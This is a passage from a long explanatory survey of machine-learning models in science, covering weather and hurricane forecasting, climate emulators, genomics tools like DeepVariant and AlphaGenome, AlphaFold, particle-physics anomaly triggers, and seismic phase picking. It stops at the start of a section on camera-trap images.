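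The learned ensemble, AIGEFS, has 31 members. To make them differ, NOAA alters the starting states and uses versions of the network saved at several points in training. Wang and colleagues rated the learned ensemble's accuracy as comparable to that of the physics-based ensemble. NOAA was more favourable in its launch text, published in insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), reporting early results that extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

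NOAA's third system, HGEFS, combines the 31 machine-learning members with 31 physics-based ones. Wang and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed either set alone across the main atmospheric variables. One likely reason, given in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, is that the two kinds of model make different types of error, which partly cancel when the models are combined.

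### The 2025 hurricane season

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares its forecasts with the "best track", its considered estimate of the storm's actual positions and wind speeds. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the official forecasts and for the models forecasters consulted, including one from Google DeepMind.

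The Center compares all the models on the same set of forecasts, so no model's score is better just because it left out difficult storms. Many models finish running too late for the forecast they are meant to inform. For these, the Center shifts the previous run to match the storm's current position, so the test covers only guidance that forecasters could have used in time.

Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill relative to a baseline:

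$$\text{skill} = 100\times\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's average error and $e_b$ is the error of a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

The table gives average errors in position, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km).

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Forecasts |
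|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official Atlantic forecast up to four days ahead and slightly less accurate at five. In the eastern Pacific, it matched the official forecast for the first day and was more accurate after that, with errors 27% smaller at four days. Cangialosi and colleagues call the Atlantic lead slight, which is fair in terms of skill. At three days, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles, and the official forecast had a skill of 72% compared with 77% for DeepMind. That difference means DeepMind's error in nautical miles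 was 18% smaller than the official forecast's.

The official forecast did better on wind speed. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time, with an error of 10.5 knots at three days compared with 12.9 for DeepMind. In the Atlantic it was better at 12 hours and at five days. The two were close in between, with DeepMind slightly better at two days.

The five-day figures come from few cases, and successive forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific because DeepMind's model was unavailable for them. Forecasters had also begun using learned models as guidance that season, so the official forecast was not independent, and some of its accuracy may come from DeepMind's model.

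### The 2026 season so far

Preliminary figures for 2026 show a larger lead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. DeepMind's five-day position errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed, and both were less accurate than a weighted blend of models that corrects for each model's past biases.

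In October, DeepMind's model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that machine-learning ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA also predicted the storm's track better than their physics-based counterparts. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center's blended forecast was better at predicting the storm's strength.

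Only one of the Atlantic's ten named storms in 2026, Isaias, became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so the season's evidence comes largely from the Pacific. The Center published its full verification of the 2025 season in March 2026, so a comparable report on 2026 is probably some months away.

Forecasters also have reason not to rely solely on the most accurate model, because its predictions can change sharply between runs. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, was the most accurate overall but shifted more from run to run than the official forecast did. Evacuations are costly and hard to reverse, so the Center accepts some loss of accuracy for a steadier forecast.

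Learned models have generally predicted the tracks of hurricanes better than their strength. A storm's track depends on large-scale winds, which a coarse grid captures well, but its strength depends on a narrow core around the eye. ECMWF's AIFS badly underestimates hurricane winds. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error by a factor of three when applied to 2025 storms, but it covers only the single forecast and not yet the ensemble. DeepMind included thousands of past storms in its model's training data, which may explain why the model forecasts strength so much better.

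### Emulators and hybrid models for climate

Climate researchers study averages and extremes over decades rather than the weather on a particular day. Physics-based climate models solve much the same equations as weather models, but they cover far longer periods and include greenhouse gases, oceans and ice. Long simulations take so much computing time that researchers can run only a limited number.

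An emulator reproduces such simulations with much less computing. ACE2, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2025, advances in six-hour steps like AIFS, but on a coarser one-degree grid with only eight vertical layers. Researchers supply the sea-surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide level. The model corrects its output so that the total mass of dry air stays constant and the moisture budget balances, which helps keep long runs stable. It can simulate about 1,500 years in a day.

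The speed of these models is most useful for studying rare events. A heatwave with a 1-in-500 chance each year will appear about twice in 1,000 simulated years, which is too few to study, but about 20 times in 10,000. For simpler quantities, such as average temperature, linear emulators need even less computing power and are hard to outperform.

ACE2 reproduces the warming of the past 80 years, but much of that warming is already present in the sea temperatures it takes as input. SamudrACE, a newer system, joins an ACE-type emulator to an ocean emulator, so it predicts sea temperatures and can generate its own El Niño events, the periodic warmings of the tropical Pacific.

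A hybrid model keeps some of the equations. In NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, a conventional solver handles the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of smaller processes such as clouds:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \text{solver}(x) + \text{network}(x)$$

NeuralGCM's solver lets the training procedure trace an error in a forecast of several days back through the solver to the neural network's weights. The network therefore learns corrections that work with the solver over many steps. If the network is trained separately, the combined model can drift or break down. NeuralGCM is also useful for forecasts over much shorter periods than climate projections. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival based partly on NeuralGCM and AIFS.

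### Why nobody can verify a projection for 2080

Climate projections are harder to test than weather forecasts. The Hurricane Center could score DeepMind's model on 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts from a single season, but researchers can check a projection for 2080 against only one outcome, more than half a century from now. The projection also depends on an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions, so if actual emissions differ, an error in the projected temperature may tell researchers little about the model.

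Good results on past climate are limited evidence that a model can predict future climate. The world warmed by less than 1 °C over the years of ERA5 data on which ECMWF trained its forecasting model AIFS, and two models can match such a record equally well but disagree about a much warmer world. Errors also have more time to build up in a climate simulation than in a weather forecast. A ten-day AIFS forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, while a simulation from now to 2080 would take nearly 79,000.

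Researchers can hold back some past years as test data, or compare an emulator with a physics-based simulation of a warmer climate. Some emulators have failed the second test, and passing it shows only that an emulator reproduces the simulation, including any errors in the simulation's projections. Physics-based projections cannot be checked in advance either, but they rely on laws of motion and radiation that will still hold in 2080. This favours hybrids such as NeuralGCM, but only for the part that the solver handles. The network supplies the effects of clouds, which are the main reason that physics-based models disagree about how much the world will warm.

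## How are they used in genomics and protein science?

Biologists can check almost any single prediction about DNA or a protein in the laboratory, an advantage that climate researchers lack, but there are too many predictions to check them all. The human genome is about three billion chemical letters long, and each letter can change into any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible one-letter changes. Models in this field are mainly used to read genomes from raw sequencing data, estimate what a change in DNA does, and predict the shapes of proteins.

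### Reading a genome

A sequencing machine reads a chromosome as a huge number of overlapping fragments, and software lines up these reads against a reference genome. People inherit one copy of most chromosomes from each parent, so if 30 reads cover a site and only one parent passed on a variant, about 15 reads should show it. The count may be 9 or 20, because each read comes from one of the two copies at random. Machines also misread letters, and software sometimes puts a read in the wrong part of the genome. A program called a variant caller has to determine which differences from the reference are real.

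DeepVariant, which Google released in 2017, treats variant calling as an image-recognition problem. It arranges the reads around a possible variant in a grid, with one row for each read (Carroll and Chang, 2020, *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0*). The grid's six layers record features such as the DNA letters, how well each read fits its place in the genome, and whether the read supports the variant. A neural network then estimates the probabilities that the person has zero, one, or two copies of the variant.

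The labels come from Genome in a Bottle, a consortium led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that has worked out the variants of seven people in great detail. Carroll and Chang put the accuracy of earlier methods on a typical short-read genome at about 99.1%, which still meant about 73,000 errors. An early version of DeepVariant made 46,000 errors, and version 1.0 made about 22% fewer, roughly 36,000. The consortium's labels covered 92% of the genome at the time, so nobody could count the errors in the rest. Those regions are mostly repetitive, which makes reads hard to place, and the error rate there is probably higher.

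Some large projects use DeepVariant. One is the All of Us Research Program, a US study that aims to enrol a million people. According to its *Genomic & Multi-omic Research Data Quality Report*, the study used DeepVariant for its 14,521 participants with long-read genomes (reads typically longer than 10,000 letters) and DRAGEN, a commercial program from Illumina, for its 535,662 participants with short-read genomes. UK Biobank, a British health study, used DeepVariant on the protein-coding DNA of about 470,000 people.

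Having only three possible outputs also limits where DeepVariant works. A potato has four copies of each chromosome, so a variant can be present in three of them, and the network has no output for that. Tumours are also difficult. If a tenth of the cells in a sample carry a mutation on one of their two copies, only about 5% of the reads will show it, which looks much like a sequencing error. Google built a separate model, DeepSomatic, for cancer. The standard version of DeepVariant was trained only on human DNA, and species with many more variants per thousand letters may need a retrained version.

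### Changes that alter a protein

A person's genome differs from the reference genome at four to five million sites, and nearly all of these differences are harmless. The ones that cause disease are easiest to find in the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins, where biologists can work out how a changed DNA letter alters the protein. A missense variant swaps one of the protein's building blocks, called amino acids, for another. Some swaps disable the protein, but many have no effect.

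AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, scores how likely a swap of one amino acid for another in a protein is to be harmful. It is an adapted version of AlphaFold, the company's model for predicting protein structure. Too few variants have reliable medical labels to train such a model, so its developers used population data instead. They gave the label "benign" to variants that are common in humans or other primates, because natural selection tends to remove harmful ones, and the label "harmful" to variants that nobody had observed. Many unobserved variants are harmless but rare, so many of these labels are wrong, but the two groups differ enough on average for a model to learn from them.

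The developers scored all 71 million possible missense variants in human proteins from 0 to 1. They used ClinVar, a public archive of variants that laboratories have classified, to set two cut-offs so that about 90% of the model's labels would be correct. These cut-offs labelled 32% of the variants likely harmful and 57% likely benign, and left 11% uncertain. A high score suggests that the protein works less well. Whether the carrier falls ill also depends on what the protein does and on whether a second, working copy of the gene can make up for the loss.

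### Changes to regulatory DNA

The other 98% of the genome includes the switches that control when, where and how strongly cells use each gene. A promoter is a switch at the start of a gene, while an enhancer can be hundreds of thousands of letters away. Other sites guide splicing, in which the cell cuts sections out of a gene's RNA copy before using it to make a protein.

AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts what laboratory experiments on that stretch would show. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,930 outputs for human DNA, called tracks. Each track is one kind of measurement in one kind of cell or tissue, such as the amount of RNA that liver cells make from each position. Some layers of the network detect short local patterns, and others connect distant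 parts of the sequence.

To score a variant, researchers run the model twice, once on the reference sequence and once with the letter changed, and compare the two predictions. For gene expression, which is how much RNA a cell makes from a gene, the score is the logarithm of a ratio:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{predicted expression with the variant}}{\text{predicted expression without it}}$$

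A score of 0 means no change in expression, and −0.69 means expression halves. Avsec and colleagues give the example of a variant that replaces an A with a C near the gene *APOL4*. It scores −1.52, so the model predicts that expression will fall to about 22% of its usual level. Data from human tissue also link the C to lower expression.

This method lets the model score variants never seen in a person. But the experimental data were paired with the reference genome, so the model learned mainly from differences between stretches of DNA, not from single-letter changes within a stretch. To make it more reliable on altered DNA, the developers trained the final version on randomly mutated sequences, using the combined predictions of earlier versions as labels. *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, a review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), finds that models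 of this type perform well on stretches of the genome they were not trained on, but less consistently on genetic variants and different kinds of cell.

### How well AlphaGenome does

In its developers' tests, AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 measures of variant effects. The exception was a laboratory test of splicing, where its average precision was 0.51, against 0.54 for the specialised model Pangolin. One of the more useful gains was in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression. With the threshold set so that 90% of these predictions were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the known variants in the test, compared with 19% for the previous leading model, Borzoi.

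Results were more mixed in an independent test, *BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), which compared model predictions with several large sets of laboratory measurements. The table gives the correlation for AlphaGenome's own outputs, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the model had to predict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effect of a mutation on splicing | 0.621 |
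| Average effect of a mutation on gene activity in two cell types | 0.532 |
| Difference in that effect between the two cell types | 0.398 |
| How far a second change in the DNA alters a mutation's effect | 0.260 |

SpliceAI, a specialised model from 2019, scored 0.674 on splicing. AlphaGenome scored slightly lower, at 0.650, even after the researchers improved its result by fitting a simple formula to its internal values.

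The last row matters because real genomes contain many variants at once. A model can look accurate on average while providing very little information about combinations of variants. When Bjerregaard and colleagues removed AlphaGenome's predictions of how the surrounding DNA changes a mutation's effect, its overall correlation fell only from 0.528 to 0.521.

Avsec and colleagues, who developed AlphaGenome, list similar weaknesses. They write that the model has difficulty with regulatory sites more than 100,000 letters from a gene and with patterns specific to one tissue. They had not tested it on whole personal genomes, on which such models are known to perform poorly. Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) add in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* that the model depends on the cell types in its training data. It also predicts only molecular effects, while disease depends on many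 other factors, including development and environment.

Outside researchers disagree about how useful these models are. David Kelley, who works at another Alphabet company and has collaborated with the developers, called AlphaGenome "incremental but real progress" in Scientific American's *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA's 'dark matter'*. Zimmer (2026), in the New York Times, quotes the computational biologist Steven Salzberg, who sees no value in such models at present. He objects partly because biologists, after 25 years of work, still have no agreed list of human splice sites to use as labels. This is a fair criticism of tests that rely on those lists, but it applies less to tests against direct measurements of splicing, on which AlphaGenome and SpliceAI both do reasonably well.

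### An atlas of nine billion changes

On 8 September 2026, Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome's predictions for every possible one-letter change in the human genome, so researchers can look up a variant instead of running the model themselves. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a petabyte of data, free for academic use. *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* (Kahn, 2026) reports an average of about 27,000 predictions per variant. Because that is too many for anyone to read, the atlas also gives each variant a single number, the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score.

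A second, much smaller model calculates the AVI score. Switzerland Omics (2026) explains that it combines ten summaries of AlphaGenome's predictions with AlphaMissense scores, other signs of damage to a protein, and measures of how little a site has changed during evolution. Its developers trained it to tell rare variants from more common ones, on the same reasoning about natural selection as for AlphaMissense. They then converted its output into a rank:

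$$\text{AVI} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{share of variants that score at least as high})$$

A score of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, 20 in the top 1%, and 30 in the top 0.1%. The score reflects a variant's rank, not its probability of causing disease. About nine million of the nine billion ranked variants score 30 or more, and most of those will never be found to cause any illness.

The score helps researchers shorten lists of candidate variants. The developers tested it on patients with rare diseases whose genetic cause was already known. It placed the causal variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an older ranking method. A researcher who checked only the top 50 would have missed the cause in about 70% of cases.

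Gareth Hawkes, a researcher at the University of Exeter, used the atlas to look for rare variants that affect blood protein levels in about 54,000 UK Biobank participants. Each variant is too rare to test on its own, so geneticists test them in groups, but harmless variants in a group hide the effect of the others. In one region, keeping only the top 1% by AVI score cut a group of 526 variants to four and revealed a link to a blood protein that had been too weak to count. Across the study, filtering with the atlas increased the number of such links by 22%. Switzerland Omics points out that this shows the filtered groups contain a larger share of variants that matter, but not that AlphaGenome correctly predicted what any one of them does. The AVI score also uses evolutionary and protein data, so the improvement may not be due to AlphaGenome alone.

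Direct measurements are a stronger test. In one experiment, the researchers made 796 variants in and around part of *DNM1*, a gene linked to severe epilepsy, and measured splicing in five cell lines. AlphaGenome's average precision was 0.943, compared with 0.940 for SpliceAI and 0.939 for Pangolin. So for splicing, the atlas is good but hardly better than existing tools. Its main addition is coverage of other kinds of regulation, for which the evidence is weaker. Žiga Avsec, who leads the company's genomics work, told reporters that the model can miss variants, particularly those in enhancers.

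### Comparing scores from different places

A researcher comparing candidate variants from across the genome needs a score of 0.1 to mean the same thing everywhere. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether this holds for AlphaGenome's raw expression scores. It used 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory elements where earlier experiments had measured the effect of nearly every one-letter change. If the scores were on a consistent scale, their spread would match the spread of the measured effects at each element. The table shows five of the 15 elements.

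| Gene | Distance from start of gene (letters) | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Correlation with measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *RET* | 9,710 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model's scores were usually too spread out close to a gene, by a factor of 2.3 at the median. They were too narrow more than 10,000 DNA letters away, with about a tenth of the measured spread. When all the variants were pooled, a variant with a measurable effect outranked one without only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

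The preprint attributes this poor result mainly to the inconsistent scale, but its figures suggest another cause. Rescaling the scores separately at each element raised the 56% only to 59%, a gain that could be due to chance. At the five most distant elements, no correlation was above 0.2, so the model ranked variants badly even within each element, which rescaling cannot fix.

The measurements are also biased because they come from reporter assays, in which researchers cut out a regulatory element and place it next to a test gene. An enhancer that normally acts from 123,000 letters away may well have a stronger effect at such close range. AlphaGenome predicts the effect at the natural distance, so some of the shrinkage may be correct. The same problem affects *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells*, in which AlphaGenome's predicted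 expression changes were almost useless for identifying the 29 of 166 variants that altered reporter activity.

Still, the model probably underrates distant sites. Avsec and colleagues found the same tendency in experiments that switched off enhancers in their natural positions. The direction of the error is fairly well established, but its size is not. A cautious user would compare raw scores only between variants at similar distances from the same gene. AlphaGenome's quantile scores cannot correct for distance, because they rank each raw score against those of common variants, which leaves the order of the variants unchanged for any one track.

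### What a clinic can do with a score

Clinical laboratories in many countries classify variants under guidelines published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. The guidelines combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether the variant occurs in affected relatives, how common it is and what laboratory tests show. Computer predictions are also used, but in the original version they could count only as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade.

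Geneticists later gave each grade a number that multiplies the odds that a variant causes disease, just as volunteers' votes changed the odds that an image showed a lens in the Euclid search. In a 2018 version, supporting evidence multiplies the odds by 2.08, moderate evidence by 4.33 and strong evidence by 18.7. If a variant starts with a 10% chance of causing disease, supporting evidence raises it to about 19% and strong evidence to about 68%. A laboratory needs 90% to call the variant "likely pathogenic", so even a prediction graded as strong evidence is not enough by itself.

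Researchers decide what grade of evidence a score provides by checking how often variants with that score are classified as harmful in ClinVar. They did this for several missense predictors in 2022, and a later study found that the highest AlphaMissense scores qualify as strong evidence. Under guidance on splicing, SpliceAI scores above a set cut-off count as supporting evidence. AlphaGenome has no such calibration. A member of its team told a user of its online forum that there was no cut-off to recommend, and that the right calibration might differ between types of variant. Google DeepMind also states that the model has not been validated for clinical use.

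It can still lead to a diagnosis by suggesting what to test. Kahn describes a patient with epilepsy whose case earlier analyses had not solved. The AVI score pointed to a variant in *DNM1*, and the underlying predictions suggested that it created a false splice site in a form of the gene found only in the brain. Earlier tests of the patient's blood had been inconclusive because blood cells barely use that part of the gene. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction, and geneticists then reclassified the variant as likely pathogenic.

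### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. It first searches for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses many such clues to place every atom.

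The AlphaFold Database, which the European Bioinformatics Institute helps run, grew to more than 200 million predicted structures in 2022. Experiments had produced about 190,000 by then. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* describes the newer DNA atlas as far less accurate than this database. One likely reason is that a protein has mostly the same shape wherever it occurs, whereas the effect of a regulatory variant depends on the cell.

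Each prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid, called pLDDT. It is the model's estimate of how well the distances from that amino acid to its neighbours would match an experimental structure. The true value for amino acid $i$, which researchers can calculate only when they have such a structure, is

$$\text{lDDT}_i = \frac{100}{4}\sum_{t}\,(\text{share of distances wrong by less than } t), \qquad t = 0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\ \text{Å}$$

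An ångström (Å) is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If 60% of the distances are within 0.5 Å, 80% within 1 Å, 95% within 2 Å and all within 4 Å, the score is about 84. The database describes scores above 90 as very high confidence and those from 70 to 90 as confident. Regions that score below 50 may look like loose ribbons, and the prediction is a poor guide to their actual shape. Many of these regions have no fixed shape in reality. In the first release for human proteins, 58% of amino acids scored above 70.

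Because pLDDT covers only short distances, it can be high throughout a protein whose overall predicted shape is wrong. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts joined by a flexible link, and the model may predict each part well but not how they fit together. The database therefore also gives the predicted aligned error, which estimates how far out of place one amino acid would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at another. A large error between two parts means that their predicted relative positions are unreliable.

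*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's predicted structures with data from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of the protein and calculate a map of where its electrons are. The team used 102 maps made without reference to any existing model of the protein, so that the maps would not favour the published experimental structures. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures.

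Much of the gap came from slight bending across the whole protein and from parts at the wrong angle. The typical difference between a prediction and the published structure was 1.0 Å, compared with 0.6 Å between two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. Even among amino acids with scores above 90, about 10% were out of place by more than 2 Å. An error of that size hardly matters for identifying a protein's family, but it can mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out the metal ions, drugs and other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape.

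Crystallographers now often use predicted protein structures to speed up their experiments. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to calculate a map, and a roughly correct structure can supply it. They then adjust the structure until it fits the data, which corrects many of the prediction's errors.

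## Which other sciences rely on them?

Crystallographers can correct a predicted protein structure because they still have the X-ray data to compare it with. Particle physicists often can't make that kind of comparison, because their detectors produce far more data than anyone can store and the equipment must discard most of it immediately. Seismologists, ecologists and brain researchers also rely on specialised models, but usually keep the original recordings or images.

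### Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva makes bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. CMS, one of its detectors, measures the resulting particles through nearly 100 million channels, and a system called the trigger selects the collisions to keep. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the trigger's two stages. The first uses custom electronics to reduce the 40 million crossings a second to about 100,000, with four microseconds for each decision. The second uses a large group of computers to reduce those to about 1,000 a second.

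The electronics hold the full data from a collision only until the first stage has processed them. If that stage rejects the collision, new data overwrite the old. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that this limits every later analysis, because nobody can recover a rejected collision.

The conventional first stage combines 141 algorithms, each designed to detect a pattern that physicists chose in advance, such as a very energetic muon. An unknown particle might not produce any of these patterns. CMS therefore added two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which select unusual collisions.

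CICADA and AXOL1TL both began as autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They train on a random sample of collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, so they reconstruct ordinary collisions well and unusual ones badly. The reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score, and training needs no labels. CICADA uses a coarse 18-by-14-pixel image of the energy in part of the detector. AXOL1TL takes a list of up to ten jets (sprays of particles), four muons and four electrons or photons, plus a measure of missing momentum.

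### Fitting a network onto a chip

The networks run on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025), in *hls4ml*, describe the software that turns a trained network into such a circuit. The software keeps the weights on the chip, because fetching them from separate memory takes too long, and it arranges the layers so that each can start on a new input while later layers process earlier ones. Bunches cross every 25 nanoseconds, so about three more collisions arrive before CICADA finishes processing one.

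The circuits also use shorter numbers. An ordinary computer often stores a weight in 32 bits. With 8 bits, three of them for the sign and the whole-number part, the smallest step is 1/32, so a weight of 0.70 becomes 0.6875. Rounding the weights after training can make a network less accurate, so the CMS teams round them during training, which then finds weights that work when rounded. Engineers can also set the least useful weights to zero and skip those multiplications.

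Each team also found a way to run only part of its autoencoder. CICADA's developers trained a much smaller network to predict the full autoencoder's score directly from the image, a method called knowledge distillation. Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics*, report that the small network takes 81.25 nanoseconds. In 2024 AXOL1TL used only its first half, which reduces each collision to eight averages, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_8$. Training pushes these towards zero for ordinary collisions, so the score was

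$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{8}\mu_i^2$$

A 2025 version went back to using reconstruction error. In *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, Giacalone (2026) reports that it caught a larger share of most types of simulated signal than the previous version when both selected the same number of collisions.

### What the new triggers caught

The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the two networks selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. The conventional triggers would have missed almost 740 million of these (fewer than one in five). As a check, physicists looked at pairs of muons in the collisions AXOL1TL selected. The Z boson, a known and fairly rare particle, stood out more clearly there than in a random sample, although nobody had programmed AXOL1TL to find it.

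Both networks tend to select busy, high-energy collisions, most of which the conventional triggers already keep. Their scores also shift when conditions change, for example when more protons collide in each crossing, so the networks need constant monitoring and periodic retraining. Physicists do not yet know whether the extra collisions the networks keep contain anything new. In November 2026, CMS's *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* described the searches as under way.

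Neither network is running now. The collider shut down for an upgrade on 29 June 2026, and CMS will next record collisions in 2030, with a very different detector. ATLAS, another of the collider's detectors, has an anomaly trigger called GELATO. In May Giacalone reported that its first stage was still selecting about one collision a second, against a target of 500.

### Picking earthquake waves

A seismometer records the movement of the ground continuously. An earthquake's fast P waves reach it first and the slower S waves follow, and the gap between the two arrival times gives the distance to the earthquake:

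$$d = \frac{t_S - t_P}{1/v_S - 1/v_P}$$

At typical speeds of 6 km/s for P waves and 3.5 km/s for S waves, each second between their arrivals corresponds to about 8.4 km of distance to the earthquake. If a model marks the S wave half a second late, the earthquake appears about 4 km too far away. Seismologists call marking arrival times "picking". Other software then groups the picks that belong to the same earthquake and calculates its location and magnitude.

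PhaseNet, one of the most widely used pickers, takes 30 seconds of ground movement in three directions, sampled 100 times a second. According to *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (2025), PhaseNet gives the probabilities that each sample is a P wave, an S wave or noise. The software records a pick wherever the P or S probability passes a threshold. EQTransformer, another common picker, also estimates whether the recording contains an earthquake.

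These models are fast enough to process whole archives. *A global-scale database of seismic phases from cloud-based picking at petabyte scale* (2025) describes running PhaseNet on 1.3 petabytes of recordings from 47,354 stations, covering 2002 to 2025. The job took less than three days and produced 4.3 billion picks.

Routine earthquake catalogues use only a small share of the recorded seismic-wave arrivals. *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* gives an example from Japan. For the same 300 earthquakes, the official catalogue had 13,765 P-wave picks from 1,246 stations, while a neural network called PickNet found 97,998 from only 782 of those stations.

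Extra picks improve the locations of known earthquakes, and they also reveal small earthquakes that the routine catalogues lack. The number $N$ of earthquakes of magnitude $M$ or above roughly follows

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

with $b$ close to 1. A method that can detect earthquakes one magnitude unit smaller should therefore find about ten times as many. *A Deep-Learning-Based Real-Time Microearthquake Monitoring System (RT-MEMS) for Taiwan* reports that all three versions of its system listed more earthquakes over a month than the official catalogue did.

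### How agencies check the picks

The Southern California Seismic Network uses PhaseNet after its real-time system makes a first estimate. *Improvements from incorporating machine learning algorithms into near real-time operational post-processing* (2025) reports that such post-processing refines the estimates for earthquakes below magnitude 3 before an analyst reviews them. PhaseNet makes two to three times as many picks as the older method, which looked for sudden jumps in signal strength, and its timing agrees slightly better with the analysts'. The network also runs PhaseNet on groups of picks that the real-time system could not combine into an earthquake. It finds the earthquake in 65–70% of the groups that contain one, and about 5% of its detections are false.

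*Toward an AI-Enhanced Near-Real-Time Earthquake Cataloging System* describes a newer design for the same region that uses four pickers instead of one. Each picker processes the same arrival many times, at different positions in its window, so a pick that appears only once can be treated as suspect.

The main known failure of learned pickers is that they miss some earthquakes that older methods found. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, compared machine-learning catalogues with the US Geological Survey's. The models had missed about 10% of the arrivals, so the new catalogues lacked up to 10% of known earthquakes. The new catalogues also contained false earthquakes. For now, it seems safer to add learned picks to a routine catalogue than to replace the catalogue with them.

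The training data may be part of the problem. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza checked eight public collections and found unlabelled earthquakes in many recordings. Training on these recordings teaches a model to treat real arrivals as noise. The error rate averaged 3.9% across the collections, but some of the largest collections had among the highest rates, so about 5.5% of all labelled earthquake recordings contained unlabelled earthquakes. The true rate is probably higher, because the check relied on PhaseNet and EQTransformer, which were themselves trained on imperfect labels.

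Very large earthquakes are so rare that training sets contain few of them. Wald (2020) suggested in *Improving Earthquake Monitoring with Deep Learning* that traditional methods may detect them better than machine-learning models do.

### Animals in photographs and sound recordings

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras in the wild. One group of 32 cameras in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) supplied about 178,000 images, over 15,000 of them from a single camera.

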